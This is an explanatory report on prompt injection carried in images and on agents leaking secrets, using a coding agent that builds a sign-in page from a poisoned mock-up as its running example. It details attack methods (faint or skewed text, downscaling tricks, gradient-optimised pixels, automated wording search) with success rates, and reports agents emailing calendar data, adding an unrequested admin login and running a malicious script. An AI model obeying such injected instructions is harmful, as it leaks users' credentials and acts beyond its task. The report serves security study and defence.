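# Prompt injection through images and other model inputs, and the leaking of secrets into generated output

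## What prompt injection is and how a model reads its inputs

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, such as a web page, a file or a picture, and the model follows them as if they came from the person it is working for. The term dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software flaws, lists prompt injection first among the risks of building on language models.

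The harm an injection can do depends on what the model can access. A chatbot with no access to outside data or tools can do little more than mislead its user. A model that opens files, reads mail and writes code can do much more harm. For example, an instruction in a picture may lead it to include a password in its code, where the attacker can later collect it.

Suppose a developer is building the sign-in page of an online shop. A freelance designer has sent her a mock-up, a picture of the finished page. She gives it to a coding agent, a model-driven program that reads a project's files and writes or runs code in it, and asks the agent to build the page. The picture includes an instruction to copy the project's configuration values into a comment in the code. The instruction is addressed to whoever builds the page and appears in small grey type at the bottom, where a copyright notice would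 normally be. The developer did not write it and has probably not noticed it. The attack succeeds if the agent adds the comment.

The mock-up is a reference image, an image that a user gives a model as a guide for its output. The line in the footer is the payload, the attacker's instruction as distinct from the file that carries it. An agent might act on the payload because of what the model receives when the developer presses enter.

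### How text and pictures become one sequence

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The input is "literally a list of integers", as the developer Simon Willison writes in *Prompt injection* (2025), his collected posts on the subject. The model exchanges each integer for a vector, a long row of decimal numbers. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 models whose vectors contain 2,048 numbers in the smaller version and 4,096 in the larger. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, where the vector at each position picks up information from the positions before it. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

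The sequence has a maximum length, called the context window. Qwen3-VL is a vision-language model, which means it takes images and text together and produces text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives its context window as 256,000 tokens, which is enough for long documents.

Several parties write into that window. The company that built the application puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the front. The user adds a request. The rest comes through the harness, the software around the model that controls what the model reads, which tools it has and which actions need approval. A tool is a function, such as opening a file, running a command or fetching a page, that the model can call by writing out the call in an agreed format. The harness executes the call and appends the result to the sequence. By the time the agent in the example writes its first line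 of code, the window may hold the system prompt, the developer's request, the mock-up, half a dozen project files and the output of a few commands.

An image must be converted into vectors before a model can process it alongside text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can classify images well if it receives them as a sequence of small squares, or patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels split into patches of $p \times p$ pixels gives $HW/p^2$ patches. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) gives the usual example of a 224 by 224 pixel image split into 16 by 16 pixel patches, which produces a sequence of 196 items instead of the 50,176 needed to read it pixel by pixel. The network lists each patch's colour values in a row (768 numbers, at three per pixel), multiplies the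 row by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a code for the patch's position.

In a vision-language model this part is called the vision encoder, and a further step fits its output to the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes these steps for Google's Gemma 3. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. A linear projection then resizes each of the 256 remaining vectors to the width that the language model uses, and they go into the prompt as visual tokens. Qwen3-VL does much the same with a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block into one token. The model then processes the visual tokens jointly with the text around them.

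Commercial providers publish less about their architecture, but their price lists show the same arithmetic. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Vision*, counts one visual token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image uses $\lceil w/28 \rceil \times \lceil h/28 \rceil$ tokens. OpenAI's *Image cost calculator* counts 32 by 32 patches for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and applies a multiplier for billing. A screen-sized mock-up of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels comes to 69 × 39 = 2,691 visual tokens on Anthropic's newer models. A payload in a footer line 400 pixels wide and 14 high, lying within one row of patches, touches about 15 of them, or around half a percent of the picture.

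A programmer can print out a text token because it is an entry in a list, but a visual token is a computed vector that isn't in any list. A filter that searches the written prompt for suspicious phrases will miss the one in the mock-up because it isn't stored as text.

The model can still read it, because developers train models to read text in images. The Qwen team collected 30 million samples for optical character recognition (OCR, the extraction of text from images), generated about 30 million more in other languages, and added millions of PDF documents. The developer in the example wants the agent to read the words in her mock-up so that it labels the "Sign in" button correctly. The model uses the same ability to read the footer.

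### No part of the sequence enforces who may give orders

Providers try to mark where each stretch of the sequence comes from with role tags, which label it as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own earlier words. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that these tags encode a ranking. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as commands.

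In the mock-up case, the ranking helps little even in theory. The developer attached the picture to her own message, so the footer text arrives inside the user's turn, under the user's tag. If the agent had opened the same file from the project folder itself, the picture would have arrived as a tool result and ranked lower.

The larger difficulty is that the tags are only more tokens. In SQL injection, the attack that prompt injection is named after, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that language models have nothing comparable, because a model does not separate data from instructions and only predicts the next token from everything so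 far. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be curable in the way that SQL injection was.

Willison demonstrated this in 2023. A training course produced with OpenAI had advised developers to put untrusted text between delimiters so that the model would summarise it and not act on it. Willison left the delimiters intact and placed a sentence, a made-up summary of that sentence and a new request between them. The model followed the new request as if the summary were already finished.

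Ye and colleagues have since looked inside models for the cause. They wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal vectors which tag surrounded a given token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In this conversation, the style of the text outweighed its tags. For text that the model had written as its own reasoning, the probe assigned an average probability of 85% that it was reasoning. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation inside user tags, where the probe assigned only a 2% probability that the same passages were user text.

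In 1,000 attempts to make an agent give up a secret, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted) rose from 2% where the probe found least confusion about roles to 70% where it found most. This correlation could have some other cause, but a separate test makes it more plausible that the confusion helps attacks succeed. The researchers planted forged reasoning in the models' input, and when they reworded it to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

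Models often ignore injected commands. In the agent tests, ordinary injections in a web page succeeded in 0–2% of attempts with every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26%. Training clearly makes models less likely to follow stray commands, but they can still do so, and the same models followed the injections in 56–70% of attempts once the attacker added forged reasoning. The tests used models from 2025 and text attacks, and the probes did not measure whether words in a picture confuse roles in the same way. The report later covers attempts to train models to separate data from instructions more firmly, or to build that separation around them.

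### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application, as when a visitor to a company's chatbot gets it to output its confidential system prompt. For some time, researchers assumed that all prompt injection worked this way.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, the victim is the user, and the attacker never interacts with the application. The attacker instead leaves instructions in content that the model will read but the user did not write, such as a web page, an email or a source file. They demonstrated the attack on code-completion tools and on Bing's chat assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. Text on a web page could steer the assistant even when human visitors could not see it. They compared processing untrusted text to running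 untrusted code.

The same paper classifies injections by how they reach the model. Some are retrieved by a search, some arrive by email, and some are entered by the user, for instance by copying text from the attacker's site and pasting it into a chat. The mock-up is an example of the last kind, since the developer attaches the file herself. It is still indirect injection, because she did not write the file's contents.

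Greshake and colleagues also expected that models able to take images would open a new route for prompt injection. Meet Patel demonstrated this in October 2023, when GPT-4 had just gained the ability to accept pictures. Patel posted an image containing only a sentence that told the model to stop describing the image and say hello. When asked to describe the image, the model said hello. The text was large, black on white, and easy for a person to see. The next section covers ways of hiding such text from people.

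For measurement one needs something stricter than examples, and Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) supply it in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. They treat a task as a pair, an instruction and some data. The user has a *target task* with instruction $s^t$ and data $x^t$. The application joins the two and gives them to the model $f$, and the user gets back

$$f(s^t \oplus x^t),$$

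where $\oplus$ stands for putting one string after the other. The attacker has an *injected task*, with an instruction $s^e$ and data $x^e$ of their own. An attack $\mathcal{A}$ combines these with the user's data into a compromised version,

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e),$$

and the model now receives $s^t \oplus \tilde{x}$. Prompt injection, by their definition, is a modification of the data that makes the application accomplish the injected task instead of the target task. Their own example is a hiring manager whose software asks a model whether a candidate has three years' experience with a certain programming library. The candidate adds a line to the résumé that orders the model to answer yes.

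In the mock-up example, $s^t$ is the request to build the page, $x^t$ is the designer's picture without the footer line, $s^e$ is that line, and $\tilde{x}$ is the picture the developer received. Here we join sequences of vectors instead of strings, which makes no essential difference. The attacker controls only $\tilde{x}$. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter $s^t$ and that the model is sound.

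The definition doesn't quite fit the sign-in page example, for two reasons. First, it has the model do the injected task *instead of* the target task, whereas a careful attacker wants the agent to build the sign-in page well and add one comment that nobody looks at. The paper's threat model does cover this case, since it allows the attacker to aim for a small modification of the correct response. Second, the attacker in the résumé case supplies $x^e$, the word "yes", but the attacker who wrote the footer line cannot supply the configuration values, because those are what the attacker is after. A leak of secrets therefore differs from a falsified answer in that the injected instruction has to refer to data the agent already holds or can fetch.

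### Jailbreaks, adversarial examples and poisoned training data

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" to mean the same thing, and Willison (2024) wrote a post to object. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get past the model's own safety training, for example by rewording a request for instructions for making a drug. Willison's definition of prompt injection, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, requires trusted and untrusted text to be joined. The mock-up example fits because it joins the developer's request to a stranger's picture. It also shows why the distinction matters in practice. The request to copy configuration values into a comment is a problem because it comes from a stranger. A developer might carelessly ask for the same thing while debugging, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has little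 reason to refuse it.

The meaning of "prompt injection" remains unsettled. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by the security vendor Pillar Security, points out that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. A success rate for "prompt injection" may therefore cover jailbreaking or prompt injection in the narrower sense, so it helps to check which before comparing two figures.

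An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a model misjudges it. The classic result is a wrong label, such as when a classifier takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. If the designer had changed some pixels in the mock-up so that the agent took a blue button for a red one, that would be an adversarial example. The developer would get a page with the wrong button, but the agent would still be doing her task. The injection in the footer gives the agent a different task. Adversarial examples also generally take an optimisation algorithm and some knowledge of the model, while Greshake and colleagues stress that an injection needs little of either, since anyone who can write a sentence can write one. The two categories can overlap, because optimised pixels can also carry an instruction.

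Training-data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection. The attacker slips material into the data from which a model learns, and the flaw ends up in the weights, the numbers that training fixes and that every user of the model shares. Prompt injection doesn't change the weights. If the developer deletes the mock-up and opens a new session, the agent is as sound as before, unless the payload has been saved in a file or a memory that the agent will load again. The terms can be confusing, because Yan and colleagues gave the name "virtual prompt injection" to an attack that works at training time. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) traces that attack to data poisoning and backdoors.

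### Where secrets sit within a model's reach

A secret is a password, a key, an access token (unrelated to text tokens) or a private record that the attacker is not entitled to see. Exfiltration means moving a secret to a place where the attacker can read it. The conditions under which exfiltration succeeds need their own section, but the starting point is where secrets are stored.

Some secrets are in the context window from the start. Developers put keys into system prompts, and users paste them into chats to get something working. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, add prompt templates, notebooks, tool definitions and tool server configurations to the list. They also trace how one pasted key is copied into conversation histories, logs, memory stores, error messages and generated code. They work for a company that sells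 a credential vault, and the paper evaluates that product, but the list is easy to check against any working project.

An agent can reach other secrets with a single tool call. Programs commonly receive their passwords through environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives each program as it starts. During development, programmers often keep these values in a plain text file called .env in the project folder. A coding agent can usually read both the variables and the file. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes current agents as able to read files, run shell commands and browse the web with little supervision, and lists credentials, environment variables and keys among attackers' targets. Ye and colleagues' test agent also had a shell and a .env file, although its task was only to summarise a web page.

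Source code also contains secrets, although developers are advised not to put them there. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets, counted 23.8 million in public commits on the code-hosting site GitHub during 2024. Kenney and colleagues rightly caution that a detector's count does not show how many of those secrets still worked. For assistants used outside programming, the equivalent source is the user's connected email and documents. Greshake and colleagues had already imagined an assistant that reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends a reply, with no human involved.

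An agent often has a legitimate reason to open such a store. The agent in the example needs the address of the shop's login service to make the sign-in page work, and that address is in the .env file. When the agent reads the file, the database password on the next line enters the same sequence as the text from the footer.

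## How an image carries an instruction

The designer in the example put the payload in the footer, in small grey type. Attackers have at least four other ways to put an instruction in a picture. They can write it plainly and rely on nobody opening the file, arrange the pixels so the words appear only when software shrinks the picture, compute pixel changes that force a particular output, or draw the request as a picture puzzle. The methods differ in who can see the payload, what the attacker has to know about the model, and how often they work. In general, an attacker who hides the payload better has to know more about the target or accept more failures.

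### Readable text in an image nobody opens

The simplest payload is a legible sentence in the image. Anyone who opens the file can read it, so the attacker relies on nobody opening it. The attacker can often count on this in a software project, because the folder may contain hundreds of icons, screenshots and diagrams that a reviewer has little reason to open. Ghostcommit, covered in a later section, used such an image to make coding agents write secrets into source code. Text filters also miss the sentence, and *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) notes that the filters used in practice against prompt injection are text filters.

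The attacker needs no access to the model's weights, but the model must be able to both read the sentence in the image and follow it. Early models often failed at this. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding written prompts to images did not work on LLaVA and PandaGPT, two open models of the time. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a test using pictures of a tiger with a written instruction not to describe the picture. All the models could repeat the text when asked, but only the larger ones, including LLaVA-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4, followed it correctly. This suggests that models become more vulnerable as they get better at following instructions.

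A capable model usually follows readable text in an image when it has no other request. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions in neon purple across the middle of everyday photographs and gave them to GPT-4-turbo. The instructions told the model to ignore the photograph and output a fixed string. The twelve wordings they tried succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts. However, each query consisted of the image alone, so the purple text was the only request the model received, whereas a coding agent also has a request from its user.

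### Competing with the user's request

In *Repeat-After-Me* (September 2026), Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested visual attacks under that harder condition. They paired each of 100 document images with an ordinary question about its contents and let the attacker change only the image. In the first of two scenarios, the system prompt contained invented personal details, such as health conditions and financial events, and an order not to reveal them. The attack succeeded if the model's answer included the detail the attacker wanted. In the second, the model had a tool that it was supposed to use only if the user's request required it. The attack succeeded only if the model called that tool with exactly the arguments the attacker had chosen, since a harness may be unable to execute a call with one misspelt argument.

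Earlier methods did badly at this. Writing the attacker's goal into the image in natural language, as the earlier benchmark VPI-Bench had done, never extracted a personal detail from any of three closed models (models that outsiders can use only through the provider's interface), and it produced the tool call in at most 18% of cases. Some earlier papers had reported success against closed models, but with easier goals or models that are now out of date. Chen and colleagues suspect that current models treat words in an image as part of the document and give priority to what the user typed.

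Their own attack therefore puts a line at the top of the picture containing the opening of an answer and an instruction to start with it. The model doesn't have to change tasks and can still answer the user's question afterwards. If the goal is a tool call, the attacker can write out the whole call. If the goal is a secret, which the attacker doesn't know, the line contains only the first words of a sentence that the secret would complete, and the model often completes it.

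An automatic search then improves the wording. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, generates 32 variants, the software tries each on the target, and Opus 4.6 scores the responses from 1 to 10. The best variant becomes the starting point for the next round. The search stops when an attack succeeds or after 50 rounds (1,600 queries). The researchers also kept a library of wordings that had worked. The table shows the share of cases in which each closed model made the attacker's tool call and, in the last column, the share in which it revealed the personal detail.

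| Model | Goal in natural language | Opening of the answer supplied | With library of wordings | With automatic search | Personal detail, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 75% | 85% | 99% |

Attacks on the study's three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 82% to 100% of cases. Supplying the opening of the answer raised the average success rate for tool calls across all six models from 8.7% to 31.7%, but it made little difference against Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, where success came mostly from the search. A successful attack on Opus 4.7 took a median of 17 rounds, or more than 500 variants.

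An attacker usually cannot run such a search in the victim's own session but can run it beforehand on their own account. The attack then depends on whether the result still works in the victim's session. When the researchers moved a finished line of text to a different document with a different question, it still produced the tool call in 30% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 56% with Gemini. Images tuned on Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. So the attack is about half as effective when the attacker doesn't know which model the developer uses.

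In all of these tests, the image was in the user's turn, as the mock-up was. Chen and colleagues did not test images returned by a tool call, and they expect the attack to work less well there because tool output ranks lower. The figures in the table may therefore be too high for an image that the agent finds on its own in the project folder.

The same paper also tested whether an image can strengthen a text injection, using a simulation of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and can connect to chat services such as Discord. OpenClaw wraps messages from strangers in warnings against following any instructions inside them. The attacker, an untrusted member of the channel, tried to make the agent overwrite one of the files that it loads into its system prompt each time it starts. Text alone, after an equally long search for an effective message, never succeeded with GPT-5.5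 and succeeded in 32% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fixed text message with an optimised image succeeded in 90% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then sent one of the images, with a message, to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini, and the agent downloaded and ran a malicious script.

The experiment did not test the image alone, so it cannot show how much of the result came from the image and how much from combining it with text. But GPT-5.5 had resisted every text attack, so the result does show that resistance to text injection is a poor guide to how a model will behave when an image accompanies the text.

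### Faint, tiny and skewed text

If people are likely to overlook the text, an attacker can put it in an image that somebody will open, such as the mock-up. The attacker still doesn't need access to the model's weights, but does need to find a way of rendering the text that the model can read and a person probably won't notice. The range of renderings that work varies from model to model.

A web page can contain white words on a white background because the browser stores the words separately from their colour. In an ordinary image file, letters of exactly the same colour as the background leave no trace. The attacker must therefore make the letters differ from the background by at least a shade, and has to work out how small that difference can be.

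Nagaraja and colleagues hid instructions in photographs. Their software divides a photograph into regions such as sky, pavement and water, picks a large one with an even texture, and writes the instruction there in a colour slightly lighter or darker than the surroundings. In one of their illustrations, the background has red, green and blue values of 37, 36 and 39 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the letter has 57, 56 and 59. When they matched each letter's colour to the patch behind it, at most 25% of attempts succeeded. Using one shade for all the letters, based on the region's average colour, worked better, and the best hidden configuration succeeded in 64% of attempts. Smaller text was less effective, even in purple. Wordings that succeeded in at least 90% of attempts at full size succeeded in 38% at three-tenths of that size and in none at one-tenth. As before, no user request competed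 with the instruction.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, when the injected instruction competed with another request, the two more resistant models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, became much harder to attack once the text was hard to see. Fading the black strip behind the text towards the colour of the page cut the attack's success rate from 47% to zero on both models. Shrinking the letters to 8 pixels cut it to 7% on Opus 4.7 and 5% on GPT-5.5. These changes had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the attack succeeded in 77% of cases with the faintest strip and 76% with the smallest letters. Placing the text in the centre of the page also reduced success, to 18% on Opus 4.7 and zero on GPT-5.5. Nagaraja and colleagues had found the top right and bottom middle of a photograph most effective for GPT-4-turbo. The developer might therefore miss the grey footer in the mock-up and the attack could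 still fail, depending on which model runs her agent.

Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues at Cisco measured legibility more systematically. They rendered 1,000 prompts as black text on a white 1,024-by-1,024-pixel square, varied the letter size from 6 to 28 pixels, and gave the images to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and a small Qwen3-VL model. At 6 pixels, between 0.3% and 24% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model. The success rate rose steeply up to 10 pixels and then levelled off, so the researchers put the threshold for reliable reading at about 8 to 10 pixels. Tilting 20-pixel text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate for three models but barely affected GPT-4o. Heavy blur reduced Claude's success rate to 0.7%.

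These prompts were harmful requests of the kind used in jailbreak research, and success meant that the model gave some useful help. The figures therefore depend both on whether the model could read the text and on whether it refused. They are good evidence for the reading threshold but weak evidence for how often a model would obey an innocent-looking instruction in a mock-up. In the same experiment, GPT-4o complied with 7.7% of the prompts as 20-pixel images and 35.6% as plain text, and Claude with 16.4% and 46.6%. For Mistral and Qwen, the two forms were about equally effective.

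In July 2026 the security vendor DeepKeep (2026) reported that an attack it calls InkJect could manipulate GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 through hidden text in images. The attacker places the image in a public code repository, and the model encounters it when a developer asks for a feature and points to that repository. The text is either near-white on a white background or skewed. DeepKeep found that skewing alone defeated OCR-based scanners, while the models could still read the words. In its main example, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a members' login with administrator credentials, without mentioning it.

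InkJect, as DeepKeep describes it, plants a credential rather than leaking one. As with the résumé in the previous section, the attacker supplies the answer in advance. The attacker uses the payload to request a way into the finished website and therefore already knows of it, so the model never has to find or copy a secret. The damage could be just as serious, but scanning the generated code for the project's existing passwords would find nothing.

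The announcement is a press release from a company that sells protection against such attacks. It says that success rates varied between models but doesn't give them. It also claims that academics had devoted little more than one paper to the subject, which was untrue by 2023. DeepKeep's technical chief says that the models would have refused the same attack as text. That conflicts with Cisco's result for GPT-4o and Claude, although Cisco used different models and openly harmful requests. The example is plausible because building a login system is an ordinary request that a model has little reason to refuse, but how often the attack works is unknown.

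### Text that appears only after resizing

Someone who zooms in on a picture can find faint text in it. Many systems shrink large images before passing them to the model, to save computation. An attacker can use this step to avoid showing the text to the user at all, because the model processes a different picture from the one the user sees.

Suppose an image measures 4,000 by 4,000 pixels and the software reduces it to 1,000 by 1,000. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, divides the original into blocks of four by four pixels, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other fifteen. The share of the original that decides what the model sees is

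$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{4{,}000 \times 4{,}000} = \frac{1}{16} = 6.25\%.$$

If the attacker knows which pixel survives in each block, they can paint the payload onto those pixels alone and leave the other 93.75% showing the mock-up. At full size, the altered pixels are spaced at regular intervals and may look like slight graininess, but the reduced image contains only those pixels. The share of pixels that survives falls with the square of the reduction, so halving each side keeps 25% and dividing each side by eight keeps about 1.6%. The attacker can therefore alter a smaller share of the pixels when a larger original is reduced to the same size.

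Other methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. Bilinear interpolation typically uses four and bicubic interpolation sixteen. If $x$ is the original image as a long list of pixel values and $W$ is the table of weights, the reduced image is $Wx$. The attacker has a target picture $t$ that contains the payload and looks for an altered image $x'$ that stays close to $x$ but satisfies

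$$Wx' \approx t.$$

This is a least-squares problem, which standard software solves quickly. It has useful solutions because a few pixels in each neighbourhood have much more weight than the rest, so a small number of changes can shift the average a long way. If every pixel had the same weight, the attacker would have to change the neighbourhood's average colour, which a person looking from a distance would also see.

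Security researchers knew about this before anyone applied it to language models. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) traces the discovery to Xiao and colleagues in 2017 and shows that the default settings of common machine-learning software were vulnerable. The usual aim then was to make a classifier misidentify the object in an image.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, applied the technique to prompt injection in working products. The attacks succeeded on Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, its developer platform Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an agent from another company. For bicubic resizing, the researchers chose pictures with large dark areas and brightened the pixels there that the resizing weights heavily. In the reduced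 image, the dark area turned red and the letters of the payload stayed black. Vertex AI Studio still showed the user the full-size picture, without the letters.

In the demonstration on Gemini CLI, the user gave the agent an image that looked harmless at full size and saw no preview of the reduced version, where the instruction appeared. The model read the instruction and used a connection to Zapier, a service that links applications to one another, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The agent didn't ask for confirmation because the researchers had used Zapier's default configuration, which set Gemini CLI to approve every tool call from that connection automatically. A confirmation request would have given the user a chance to notice an email that nobody had requested.

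This method requires more knowledge of the target than visible text does. The attacker must know which resizing method the software uses, what size it reduces the image to, and how its library implements the method, since libraries differ in how they align and smooth pixels. Trail of Bits worked this out for each product by submitting test images of checkerboards, circles and slanted edges and studying the resulting distortions. If an attacker guesses wrong, the instruction will probably be blurred. The firm reported which products it had compromised but gave no success rates.

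*Chameleon* (2025) describes software that adjusts an image after each response from the target model. The paper reports success in 84.5% of attempts across different scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for images prepared in advance. The gap suggests that feedback from the target greatly improves the success rate, so an attacker who gets only one attempt is at a disadvantage.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, describe a different approach that doesn't require knowledge of the resizing software. They trained an image generator to work letters into busy textures such as foliage, woven fabric or reptile scales. At 512 by 512 pixels the texture hides the letters, but at 64 by 64 the fine detail disappears and the broad shapes remain. They made 300 images and asked four closed models what text they could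 see. On average, the models missed the payload at full size but reported it at 64 pixels in 58.75% of cases. The rate was 17.68% at 128 pixels and 5.6% at 336 pixels.

Few current systems would shrink a picture to 64 pixels a side. Gemma 3, for example, takes 896 by 896 pixel images, so the textured images are a minor threat at the sizes models normally receive. The result doesn't limit the Trail of Bits method in the same way, because that method works on individual pixels and the payload can be quite large and sharp after the image is shrunk.

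To measure how often reading the text led to action, Zhao and colleagues also placed the images on web pages and had agents carry out tasks there. An agent based on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction on 67.67% of the pages and acted on it in 4%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. Baseline images, which were not trained for this purpose, led to such actions in 2.33% and 1.67% of cases, respectively. Counting how often a model can recite hidden text may therefore greatly overstate how often an agent would obey it.

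### Pixel changes computed to force an output

The methods so far all put words into the image. An attacker with a copy of the model can instead search for pixels that produce the desired output, without adding any words. This is the technique used to make adversarial examples, except that the target is a whole text instead of a wrong label.

Let $x$ be the original image, $q$ the user's request and $y^*$ the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a changed image $x'$ that solves

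$$\max_{x'} \; p(y^* \mid x', q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The first part is the probability that the model produces $y^*$ when it receives the changed image and the request. The second part limits the largest change to any single colour value, written $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$, to at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, each red, green or blue value can shift by at most 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice.

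A model produces text one token at a time, so the probability of the whole output is a product over its $T$ tokens,

$$p(y^* \mid x', q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y^*_t \mid x', q, y^*_{1}, \dots, y^*_{t-1}).$$

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower this product. The software moves all the pixels a little in the helpful direction, cuts back any that have exceeded the limit, and repeats this many times. Pixel values can change in small enough steps for this to work. Text is harder to optimise because a token can only be swapped for a different one.

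Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced the technique as a form of indirect prompt injection in July 2023, after two simpler ideas had failed. Words written in the image had no effect on their models. They also tried to find an image whose vectors matched those of a written instruction, but the vision encoder produces vectors unlike those of text, and no image came close enough. They then optimised the image to produce a chosen output. In one version, the image made the model repeat a phishing message. In another, it made the model state the attacker's instruction in its first answer. Because that answer stayed in the conversation, the model followed the instruction in later turns, for example by talking like a pirate. This version was easy to spot because the user could read the instruction. The researchers set no limit $\varepsilon$ on the changes to the image and described their examples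 as proofs of concept.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, added the limit and measured how often the attack worked on a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. Since an attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, they optimised each image over 52,000 requests at once and tested it on 1,000 others. The first goal was to make the model output an exact sentence that sent the user to a malicious website. With $\varepsilon$ at 2/255, the attack never worked. At 4/255 it worked for 94% of requests, and at 32/255 it worked for all of them.

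Another of their goals, closer to the leaking of secrets, was to make the model write a command that emailed everything the user had typed to the attacker. The output couldn't be a fixed text, because it had to contain words the attacker had never seen. Bailey and colleagues therefore defined the target as a function $B(q)$ that places the user's text $q$ inside the email command, and optimised the image so that the model would produce $B(q)$ for any $q$. This succeeded for 80% of requests at 4/255 and 96% at 32/255. When the attacker could alter only a fixed square of 60 by 60 pixels, about 7% of the picture, the fixed sentence still worked for 95% of requests but the email command for only 4%, evidently because it is harder to make the model copy unknown text into a correct command than recite a sentence.

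Later work made the effect less obvious to the user. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, describes images that control the style, sentiment or point of view of a model's answers, while the answers still fit what the image shows.

A major weakness of computed changes is that they are fitted to the model used to compute them. Images that Bailey and colleagues made for LLaVA had no effect on another open model, BLIP-2, and images made for BLIP-2 had no effect on LLaVA. An image optimised on LLaVA and a third model together worked in 99.8% of tests on LLaVA and 80.6% on the third model, but still failed completely on BLIP-2. The developers of closed models don't release their weights, so an attacker would need an image computed on other models that also works on the closed one.

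Chen and colleagues used their document questions to test whether newer techniques had solved the problem. A method that optimises images against four openly available vision encoders never succeeded on any of the six models. A stronger version they built, using three recent open vision-language models and no limit on the size of the changes, also never succeeded. A third method, which gradually adjusts the image towards a written version of the instruction, reached a 10% success rate on one model's tool calls and at most 1% elsewhere on the closed models.

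Their explanation starts from the number of possible outputs. A classifier with $K$ labels has $K$ possible answers, and an attack succeeds if it pushes the image across the boundary between two of them. A language model with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens has $N^L$ possible outputs of length $L$. With 100,000 tokens and a tool call 20 tokens long, there are $10^{100}$ possible outputs, and only one is right. Small differences in how models split text into tokens or lay out a conversation may be enough to produce a wrong one. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits the pattern of results.

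A Machine Heart article reports on ETH Zurich research in which small image changes, computed on public vision encoders, misled closed models about what a picture showed. The attack did not need to produce an exact output, which may be why it transferred to those models. It could make a model confirm a false picture as genuine, but it does not give the model a new task and by itself would not get a password out of a project folder.

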